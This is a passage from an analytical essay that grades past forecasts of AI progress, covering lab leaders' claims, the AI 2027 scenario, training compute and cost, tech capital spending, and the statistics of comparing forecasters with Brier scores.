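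Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use AI agents. By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Staff were also running more experiments per person than ever, but the company had much more computing power than the year before.

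The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

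Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observes that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment. The high intervention rate doesn't disprove the claim, because human interns also need help, but whether OpenAI met the goal depends on what "intern" means. Someone who expected an assistant that could work alone for three days would probably say OpenAI had missed the goal, while someone who expected a fast, closely supervised helper might say it had met the goal months earlier.

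Unlike a forecaster, a company can also help make such a goal come true. OpenAI could assign more researchers and computing power to the project, or announce success on the most favourable reasonable definition. Meeting the goal still required technical progress, and companies sometimes miss their own targets. But this success is better evidence that OpenAI can plan a year ahead than that Altman can predict what the rest of the field will do.

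### Former staff who published numbers

The AI 2027 scenario describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its creators compared the first year with what happened. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The group also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they decided they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025.

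They got the 65% figure by averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. When they gave each prediction equal weight, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%, which would have made their predictions look more accurate.

Their grade for METR's task time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace that one of their forecasting models implied for an AI 2027 scenario, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they originally shared, because they had drawn the graph incorrectly. Readers in 2025 saw the incorrect graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for what the group told the public.

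The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, AI agents struggled to find widespread use as personal assistants in 2025, while coding agents began to change how programmers work. Some of these predictions were easy, and the group admits that one long passage about how developers train models was already true at publication. Others were vague. A commenter objected that the scenario never defines what it means to update a model "frequently". The clearest miss was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the group now estimates at zero to two months.

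The 65% pace is relative to a scenario that was faster than these forecasters expected. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but the group's rough median at the time was 2028. If that means mid-2028, about 39 months after publication, steady progress toward the median date would have been about 60% as fast as the scenario. By this rough calculation, AI progress in 2025 was about what the group's median forecast implied.

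#### Two earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT, so any success it had didn't come from inside information. The scenario sometimes expected too little progress as well as too much. In it, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a system that ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league, so AI came close to that milestone, and arguably reached it, about three years early. But the scenario is a story with few probabilities, and readers can choose which sentences to count as predictions.

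In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". That claim can't be proven wrong before the end of 2027, and possibly not even then. He also predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. Leading models now do well on tests of professional tasks, but he didn't name a test that would determine whether his prediction came true.

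Aschenbrenner's forecast about open models, which anyone can download and run, is easier to check. He expected them to fall behind as the leading companies kept their methods secret. Instead, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others kept releasing open models that were probably months behind the best proprietary ones, at much lower prices. The very best models are still proprietary, but he also argued that secrecy would give the United States a lasting lead, and a lead of several months is weak support for that.

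His revenue forecast was much closer. He sketched a path to $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. By March 2026, with three months left and revenue growing quickly, the most generous count was about $60 billion, within a factor of two of his figure.

### What insiders know and what they gain

Company leaders see test results before the public does. Some OpenAI employees presumably knew about o3 before its announcement surprised AI Digest's respondents. This advantage may not last long, though. In early 2026, a commenter on AI Futures Project's grading guessed that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff.

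Insiders did better when they could influence the outcome, as Anthropic could with its safety level and OpenAI could with its research intern. Early access to results does not seem to be their main advantage. It should help leaders most on questions about their own company over the next few months, but Amodei was wrong about code, which on the charitable reading was such a question.

Lab leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. Investors pay more for a company that seems close to a breakthrough, and Redwood Research argues that Amodei had an incentive to imply both that AI was advancing quickly and that his prediction had come true. It worries that Anthropic will be slow to admit it was wrong if powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027. Forecasters can also remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. In his 2026 interview, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected,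 "plus or minus a year or two". Many of his predictions looked only two or three years ahead, so that margin is wide enough to cover a very large error.

Some of what insiders publish is hard to explain as fundraising. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend when OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called on companies to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic published a lower figure for the share of code written by AI than its leaders had publicly estimated, and explained the difference. Redwood Research recommends trusting precise claims in such official documents much more than a chief executive's offhand remarks, because more people check the claims before publication.

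Former employees no longer need to promote their old company's products, but they can have other interests. Aschenbrenner, for example, now runs an investment fund that bets on AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published numbers in advance and graded them afterwards, which makes their record easier to judge than any current leader's. Their revenue forecast in AI 2027 was about 10% too low, while the AI Digest survey's median was almost 50% too low. The AI 2027 forecast was easier to make, because it covered one company instead of three and came out three to four months later.

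Redwood Research worried that its criticism of Amodei would discourage leaders from making specific predictions. Amodei had given a percentage and a deadline, so people could show that he was wrong. Redwood asked company leaders for more forecasts covering the next three to 12 months, with clear resolution rules, about things that matter more than lines of code, such as which software tasks AI will be able to do by itself.

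## Forecasts of training compute, training cost and capital spending

Much of AI's progress has come from training larger models on more data, which takes more computing power and money. Many AGI forecasts therefore predict how quickly computing power and spending will grow. These predictions cover training compute, training cost and capital spending, which are easy to confuse.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Training cost is the dollar cost of that compute, usually for the final training run alone. Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A company can raise its capital spending without training a bigger model, for example to buy more chips to serve its customers.

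### How the outcomes become known

Capital spending is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can add up the figures in the companies' quarterly accounts.

AI companies seldom publish how much compute they used, so most of the figures are estimates by Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* republishes them with a warning that they carry some uncertainty. An outsider may have to guess how many chips a company used, how many days it ran them and how close they came to their top speed. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips run at 40% of their top speed, and about 2.3 × 10²⁵ if they run at 30%.

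Cost estimates also require a guess about prices. The same run uses 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $43 million at $2 an hour and $86 million at $4. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* instead estimates cost from how much computation a dollar's worth of graphics chips could typically do. The two methods can give quite different costs for the same model. Epoch AI's projections leave out researchers' salaries, which Fortune (2024) calls considerable.

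Because of these gaps, some forecasts can't be scored. In February 2024 Metaculus (2024) opened a question about a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The crowd gave it a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so the forecasts didn't count. For an older question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), Metaculus has shown two different results alongside the same median crowd forecast of about 17,000. One result is 13,500, which would make the forecast slightly too high, and the other is 321,000, which would make it far too low. The site may have attached results for different years to one forecast, which can't be scored without knowing which result belongs to it.

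Companies may also keep a large training run secret, so the largest run known to the public may not be the largest so far. Ajeya Cotra, who published a forecast of AI timelines in 2020, dated her cost predictions by when a company finishes a run, and expected outsiders to hear of it later.

### The cost of the largest training run

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The final medians were $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who analysed the answers with the Forecasting Research Institute.

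The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and came down during the debate, while the superforecasters' rose a little. Both groups ended up too low, so the debate probably made the experts less accurate on this question, though it may have helped on others.

Few AI specialists answered this question, so Hadshar pooled the forecasts of all the tournament's experts. About two thirds of these experts specialised in AI or in catastrophic risks generally, and the rest worked on other subjects, so the $60 million figure isn't a forecast by AI researchers.

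The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of resolved questions gives no outcome for this one, but a related Metaculus question provides a minimum. *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened in June 2023, and its first year, probably 2023, resolved at $178 million. The tournament asked for the largest experiment up to the end of 2024, so the answer is at least $178 million if the costs are calculated in the same way. In that case, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of at least five, and the experts by a factor of at least three.

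The experts' forecast matches Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of $60 million for the largest reasonable training run that year. But the experts were forecasting the end of 2024, and by then companies had had another year or more to train something bigger.

#### Why the forecasts were so low

The written arguments that Hadshar quotes show that the tournament's participants knew about the rapid past growth but had decided that it was over. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that an earlier trend implied a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion by 2021, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. That gap must have made the trend look like a poor guide.

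Others argued that companies were running out of money or data. Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022, and one forecaster wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. Research on DeepMind's Chinchilla model had recently shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of training text. One team concluded that the shortage of text would lead to smaller models and less compute in the near term, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 probably took more than 30 times as much compute to train as Chinchilla.

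Extending the longer trend would have given a more accurate forecast, although each of these arguments was reasonable, as is often the case with advice to distrust exponential growth. Epoch AI found that the cost of training machine-learning systems grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.1, from 2009 to July 2022. At that rate, a cost of $10 million in October 2022 would grow to about $120 million by the end of 2024. This baseline is slightly unfair to the participants because Epoch AI published its calculation after they had finished, but the data end three months before the tournament closed.

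The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts implied that spending on the largest experiment would grow by only 6% to 11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' forecasts implied 6% to 20%. In April 2024 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune that costs were still roughly tripling each year, because compute was growing fourfold while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3.

#### Cotra's path and Amodei's

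Cotra predicted in 2020 that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. She estimated that the largest unpublished run had cost about $2 million to $8 million, so reaching $1 billion by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months for five years. After that, she expected it to double about every two years.

Cotra asked how much companies could afford to spend on training if AI kept improving. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a company might spend a few hundred million dollars on training after showing only promising research results. In one tournament team's account of its main disagreement, members with low forecasts multiplied the cost of existing projects by a modest amount, while members with high forecasts followed Cotra in looking at technology companies' budgets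 and the cost of national megaprojects.

Epoch AI's figure of about $490 million for xAI's Grok 4 may be the best public estimate of the cost of a very large training run in 2025. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast from five years earlier was twice the outcome. The headline forecast on Metaculus's cost question was also higher in 2025, at $734 million. By either figure, Cotra was much closer than the tournament participants, who made their forecasts two years after she did and for an earlier date. In 2023, Hadshar had already called the tournament's inaccuracy "striking" for the same reason.

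Dario Amodei forecast steeper growth. In his November 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman, he guessed that the leading companies were working at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected a few billion dollars in 2025, perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and attempts to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

If he meant the price of a single training run, his figure for 2025 was several times too high. But he was probably talking at least partly about the cost of building a cluster, the linked chips a company uses to train its models. A cluster costs far more than any single run because the company uses it for many runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading systems contained more than 100,000 AI chips and had hardware costs of billions of dollars. Measured against those costs, "a few billion" for 2025 was about right. His $100 billion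 figure was for what companies would be attempting by 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

The Metaculus crowd forecast training cost fairly well, but over a much shorter period. Its median forecast for the year that resolved at $178 million was $127.7 million, and the result fell inside the middle half of its forecast distribution ($60 million to $214 million). At most 25 people had forecast on the question, and the deadline was probably six months after it opened. By then GPT-4 was public and forecasters could see that spending had not levelled off.

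The question's scale stops at $1 billion, which is a problem for later years because a forecaster who expects a $5 billion run can't enter that figure. The crowd's medians for the remaining years were $379 million, $873 million and the $1 billion maximum.

### Training compute

Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) opened in October 2022, while the tournament participants were finishing, and covered 2023, 2025 and three later years. The public and a group of about 20 professionals from the top 2% of the site's forecasters answered it separately. An average of 19 members of the public answered each of the project's questions, and at least ten of the professionals answered every one. Metaculus published both groups' forecasts in early 2023 in *Forecasting Our World in Data*.

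The professionals' median forecasts were 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 2023 and 2.9 × 10²⁵ for 2025, and the public's were 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵. A language model read these figures from the tables in that publication, so they may contain transcription errors, but both groups' forecasts were almost certainly too low. The largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025.

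Both groups' forecasts were too low for both years, and the professionals, who had been selected for their better records on other subjects, were further off. For 2025 the outcome was about 17 times the professionals' median and eight times the public's. The two dates belong to one question, and anyone who underestimated growth in the first year had a lower starting point for the next two, so the result is weak evidence about which group forecasts AI better in general.

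The professionals' reasoning explains the error. According to Metaculus, they thought a model larger than Google's Minerva was likely but not guaranteed in 2023, and they expected compute to double about every ten months for the next few years. Minerva used roughly 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2022. Doubling every ten months from there gives 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025, close to both groups' medians.

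The actual trend was much steeper. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, doubling about every six months. From the same starting point, that rate gives 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2025, which is within a third of the estimated outcome.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues reported in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training compute was doubling about every six months for notable models and about every ten months for the especially large models that had appeared since late 2015. A forecaster that year could have used either rate. The slower one was the natural choice because the question concerned the largest model, but it gave the worse forecast. The two rates give 2025 forecasts that differ by a factor of more than seven.

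The crowd in Metaculus's earlier AI tournament overestimated growth in computing, but those questions were about hardware, not how much computing a company would devote to one model.

#### AI 2027 and the largest run

Forecasts of enormous training runs were no longer unusual by April 2025, when the AI 2027 scenario was published. In the scenario, the leading company's latest public model in late 2025 took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The largest known run turned out to be Grok 4's, which used about half that much.

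AI Futures Project judged that compute was mostly on pace, "with the possible exception" of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group was very uncertain about this, because companies disclose so little that a larger run could have gone undetected.

The difference affects how to read the group's generally good marks on compute, because a company's total stock of chips can grow on schedule while its largest single training run does not. In forecasting AI timelines, the group is also less sure how capable a model a given amount of compute will produce than how much compute there will be.

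#### The break at GPT-5

Each of OpenAI's numbered models had taken far more compute to train than the one before, until GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could improve models a great deal by training them further on reasoning after the initial training on text. Expanding that later stage was a faster way to a better product than another enormous initial run.

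Extending the trend in training compute would have given a badly wrong forecast for OpenAI's next flagship model but a close one for the largest training run by any company, because a record can't fall and xAI set a new one with Grok 4. For years before that, the two questions had nearly the same answer.

The break also makes the largest run a weaker measure of how much a company is investing in better models. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute spending. The rest goes to work such as experiments and trial runs. A forecaster could correctly predict that companies would devote large amounts of computing power to research but still be wrong about the size of the largest run.

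### Capital spending

The obvious forecasters of capital spending are the stock-market analysts who publish estimates for each company. The average of their estimates, known as the consensus, affects share prices, and they can question the companies' executives every quarter. They also have far more information than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did, because companies such as Amazon and Microsoft often tell them roughly how much they plan to spend.

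Analysts underestimated growth in the largest cloud and AI companies' capital spending in 2024 and 2025. In *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), Goldman Sachs reported that consensus estimates at the start of both years implied growth of about 20%. Actual growth exceeded 50% each year.

AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that grades public predictions with the help of AI, puts the combined spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at about $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. An AI-assisted tracker isn't a strong source, but its 2025 figure is close to the $410 billion reported by Tom's Hardware. If the totals are right, spending grew by 84% in 2025, while growth of 20% would have brought it to only $269 billion.

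In December 2025 the consensus forecast for 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs. After first-quarter results, the four companies other than Oracle planned to spend about $725 billion, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The companies could still cut these plans, but most of the year has passed.

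Analysts have a reason to stay close to company guidance, and companies have a reason to promise less spending than they may need. Investors dislike surprises about spending. If analysts treated the guidance as a central estimate when it was closer to a minimum, they would keep underestimating spending, but this doesn't explain why they failed to correct for it after 2024.

Repeating the previous year's growth rate would have done better for 2026. Assuming another 84% rise from $413 billion gives about $760 billion, 5% above the four companies' spring plans. Few people would have been comfortable forecasting a second year of such growth. The close match is partly luck, and the same method will fail badly in whichever year spending levels off.

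Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a similar boom in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He sketched a path for annual AI investment of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The four companies' plans for 2026 are already 45% higher than his figure for that year. The comparison is loose because his figure covers AI investment by everyone, while the companies' totals cover only their own spending and include ordinary warehouses and offices. Still, his figure was almost as close to the spring plans as the December 2025 consensus, which came 18 months later.

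#### A panel forecast that depends on the definition

The Metaculus public and professionals forecast total annual investment in AI companies rather than capital spending. Their median forecasts for 2025, as read by the language model, were $489 billion for the public and $340 billion for the professionals, in 2021 dollars. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private investment in 2025 at about $345 billion and corporate investment of all kinds at $582 billion. After adjusting for inflation of roughly 19%, these are about $290 billion and $490 billion in 2021 dollars.

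The public was almost exactly right under the broad definition, and the professionals were closer under the narrow one. The question's data series follows something like the narrow definition and excludes technology companies' spending on their own data centres. The forecasts are therefore almost no evidence of whether either group foresaw the boom in capital spending, even though "investment in AI" sounds like the same thing.

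LEAP's questions about very large data centres would be a better test, but no scores for them seem to be available.

### The errors on one scale

Forecasts of quantities that grow by multiplication are easiest to compare by dividing the outcome by the forecast. The ratio is 1 if the forecast was perfect, above 1 if it was too low, and below 1 if it was too high. The base-10 logarithm of this ratio has equal size whether the forecast was too low or too high by a given factor, so a forecast ten times too low scores 1, one ten times too high scores −1, and a perfect one scores 0.

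For the tournament's superforecasters, the calculation is

$$\frac{\$178\text{ million}}{\$35\text{ million}} = 5.1, \qquad \log_{10} 5.1 = 0.71.$$

The table applies it to each forecast that has a usable outcome. The table omits Amodei's path because it is unclear whether he meant training runs or clusters. The trend rows extrapolate growth of 3.1 times a year in cost and 4.1 times a year in compute.

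| Forecast | Lead time | Forecast value | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training cost** | | | | | |
| Cotra, for 2025 | About 5 years | $1 billion | About $490 million | 0.5 | −0.31 |
| Tournament superforecasters, for end-2024 | 2.2 years | $35 million | At least $178 million | At least 5.1 | At least 0.71 |
| Tournament experts, for end-2024 | 2.2 years | $60 million | At least $178 million | At least 3.0 | At least 0.47 |
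| Trend, for end-2024 | 2.2 years | $120 million | At least $178 million | At least 1.5 | At least 0.17 |
| Metaculus crowd, probably for 2023 | Up to 6 months | $128 million | $178 million | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | | | | | |
| Metaculus professionals, for 2025 | About 3 years | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 17 | 1.24 |
| Metaculus public, for 2025 | About 3 years | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.6 | 0.88 |
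| Trend, for 2025 | About 3 years | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| Metaculus professionals, for 2023 | About 1 year | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 | 0.89 |
| Metaculus public, for 2023 | About 1 year | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 | 0.59 |
| AI 2027, for late 2025 | 8 months | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| **Capital spending** | | | | | |
| Aschenbrenner, for 2026 | 2.5 years | $500 billion | $725 billion planned | 1.45 | 0.16 |
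| Wall Street consensus, for 2024 | 1 year | 20% growth | Over 50% growth | At least 1.25 | At least 0.10 |
| Wall Street consensus, for 2025 | 1 year | 20% growth | 84% growth | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Wall Street consensus, for 2026 | 1 year | $527 billion | $725 billion planned | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The Metaculus crowd had the smallest error on training cost among the human forecasters, but Cotra's forecast is more impressive because she was within about a factor of two from five years ahead. AI 2027 came closest on training compute, from eight months ahead. Over longer periods, the Metaculus public was more accurate on compute than the professionals, and the steeper trend line was more accurate than both. Aschenbrenner was about as accurate as Wall Street on capital spending, from more than twice as far ahead.

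People may remember Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts, like company leaders' remarks, because they were bold, whereas the organisers of the tournament and the Metaculus project recorded every participant's answers.

#### Was money harder to forecast than compute?

Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, while AI Futures Project judged its own compute predictions to be mostly on pace. These results suggest that forecasters predict growth in computing power well but underestimate revenue.

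The table doesn't support this for forecasts made in 2022. The largest forecasting errors in the table are on compute, and all of those early forecasts were too low.

But the ratios also make Wall Street look better than it was. Capital spending less than doubled in 2025, so even an analyst who predicted no change would have been off by only a factor of 1.8. The largest training run grew about 185-fold between mid-2022 and 2025, which left room for enormous errors. A fairer comparison asks how much of the growth each group foresaw, again measured in logarithms. For the 2025 consensus the answer is

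$$\frac{\log_{10} 1.20}{\log_{10} 1.84} = \frac{0.079}{0.266} = 30\%.$$

By the same calculation, the Metaculus professionals foresaw 45% of the growth in training compute up to 2025 and the public 61%. With a starting training cost of $10 million, the tournament's superforecasters foresaw at most 44% of the growth in cost and its experts at most 62%. The analysts, who had the most information and the shortest lead time, foresaw the smallest share of the growth. These percentages depend on the starting figures, and those for 2022 are estimates, so a gap of a few points is not meaningful. Overall, forecasters missed a large part of the growth in both spending and compute.

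More recent forecasts follow a different pattern. AI 2027's figure for the largest training run was about twice the actual figure, while the December 2025 consensus for capital spending was still well below what companies planned a few months later. Since GPT-5, then, it has been partly true that people underestimate spending but not compute, at least when "compute" means the largest single run. Companies kept buying chips very rapidly and used more of them for experiments, later stages of training and serving customers.

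## How much these records can prove

The median forecasts in the 2016 researcher survey had a Brier score of 0.21, and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no AI questions. These similar scores are no evidence that researchers and the crowd are equally good at forecasting AI.

The researchers and the Metaculus crowd forecast different questions at different lead times. Levermore graded the researchers' forecasts for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code, at a single lead time of five and a half years. Metaculus averaged the crowd's score over the whole life of each question, including its last days, and some of its questions were about AI laws or company funding. The share of "yes" outcomes probably differed too. AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, so always answering 31% would have scored 0.215. In the Metaculus category that drew the "near chance" criticism, always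 answering with that category's share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.232.

Luck could also move either score a long way. On Levermore's grading, the researchers' scores on single tasks run from 0.01 to 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.31. With 32 tasks, the standard error is about 0.05, so a 95% interval around the average runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.32, even if the tasks were independent. Metaculus simulated its 64 questions and found that a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. When Levermore changed his mind about two tasks, the researchers' score moved from 0.19 to 0.21, a change several times the size of the gap between them and the crowd.

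### How many questions a comparison needs

A fairer comparison takes questions that both sources answered and looks at the difference between their Brier scores on each one. Suppose one source is really better by 0.05 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. (That is the standard deviation when one forecaster says 75% and another says 50% about events that are coin tosses.) The checker will announce a difference only if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of independent questions needed is

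$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.25}{0.05}\right)^2 = 196.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% rule and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the true difference quadruples the number of questions needed.

| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | About 13 |
| 0.10 | About 49 |
| 0.05 | About 196 |
| 0.02 | About 1,225 |

Detecting a given gap between two sources takes fewer questions when they usually agree closely, because their score differences vary less. The scores of Metaculus's two forecasts differed by 0.025 on AI questions. Detecting that gap would take 784 questions if the score differences had a standard deviation of 0.25, but only about 125 if the standard deviation were 0.10.

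No comparison between human sources on AI has close to 196 shared questions. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions, enough to detect a difference of about 0.11, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives both groups' probabilities for only four AI outcomes. By the same rough formula, the smallest difference that four questions can reliably detect is 0.35, which is larger than the gap between perfect foresight and answering 50% every time.

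Adding forecasters doesn't make up for having few questions. Epoch AI compared AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 with those who expected it later. Across the five benchmarks, the later group had the better mean score (0.059 against −0.014, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A test like this treats the respondents as the sample, so it can only show whether the two kinds of forecasters differed on these five benchmarks. Even a tiny p-value from ten thousand respondents wouldn't show how the groups would do on five others.

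### Why twenty questions can count as three

The calculation above assumes that every question provides separate information. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of $r$, an average over $n$ questions is only as reliable as an average over

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 20 ÷ 6.7, or about 3. As the number of questions grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ $r$, so even a thousand such questions would count as only 3.3. It helps much more to add subjects. Ten unrelated subjects with 20 questions each would count as about 30 independent questions.

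Scores on AI benchmarks rise together partly because the same general-purpose models take most of the tests. For example, developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in many steps before answering, which helps with both solving hard mathematics problems and finding faults in large programs. When OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, it reported much higher scores than any earlier model's on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite strongly correlated with scores on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. A forecaster who failed to anticipate reasoning models could therefore have gotten several questions wrong through that one mistake.

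If experts give higher forecasts than superforecasters on every benchmark, one unexpected advance favours the experts on all of them. If each group gives higher forecasts on half the benchmarks, the same advance helps both, so much of its effect on the comparison cancels out. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four benchmark outcomes. If the correlation between those outcomes was 0.5, the four questions provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

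### Which questions people ask and grade

Writers of benchmark questions need tests that developers will keep reporting and on which scores can still rise. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often get close to the maximum within two years of release. Question writers therefore tend to pick tests on which scores are about to rise quickly, which favours forecasters who expect fast progress.

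A person who expects little change could look badly wrong on benchmarks but skilled on yes-or-no questions, many of which ask about dramatic events that don't happen. According to Metaculus, 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve "no", as did 80% of those in one of its tournaments for forecasting bots. Answering 30% to every main-feed question would score 0.21, the same as the 2016 researchers.

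The choice of which predictions to grade introduces more bias. People write retrospectives about memorable surprises and quote company leaders' boldest remarks. Questions about when AI will reach a milestone add another problem, because they can resolve early only if AI reaches the milestone early. The tournament's International Mathematical Olympiad question has resolved because AI reached gold-level performance in 2025. If it hadn't, the question would presumably still be open, and the superforecasters would not yet have received credit for their caution.

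The mix of questions can decide which group scores better, even if the forecasts stay the same. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better). Suppose some questions in a set have exactly those forecasts and outcomes, and the rest are about slow-moving subjects, where superforecasters say 10%, experts say 20% and the event doesn't happen. On the slow-moving questions, superforecasters score 0.01 and experts 0.04.

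| Mix of 20 questions | Superforecasters | Experts | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 surprises, 10 slow-moving | 0.482 | 0.438 | Experts |
| 4 surprises, 16 slow-moving | 0.199 | 0.199 | Tie |
| 2 surprises, 18 slow-moving | 0.104 | 0.120 | Superforecasters |

In the real tournament, experts were more accurate on AI benchmarks and superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, so the near-tie overall depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers happened to ask. Scoring each subject separately would avoid this problem, but each score would rest on even fewer questions.

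### When the recorded outcome is faulty

The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the question resolved at 80.9%, so they seem to have expected too much. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, gave reasons to doubt that conclusion in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It took the 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Often the tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention. In one case they required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

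A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score 83.6%, less than the median forecast of 88%. But models can sometimes pass a flawed problem by reproducing the original solution from their training data. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. The model that scored 80.9% solved about 89% of the other 418 problems if 31 of its successes were on flawed ones, and about 97% if none were. In both cases, 88% was not too high for the problems that worked properly. Memorized solutions may have helped on those too, though, so neither percentage measures how well AI fixes unfamiliar software.

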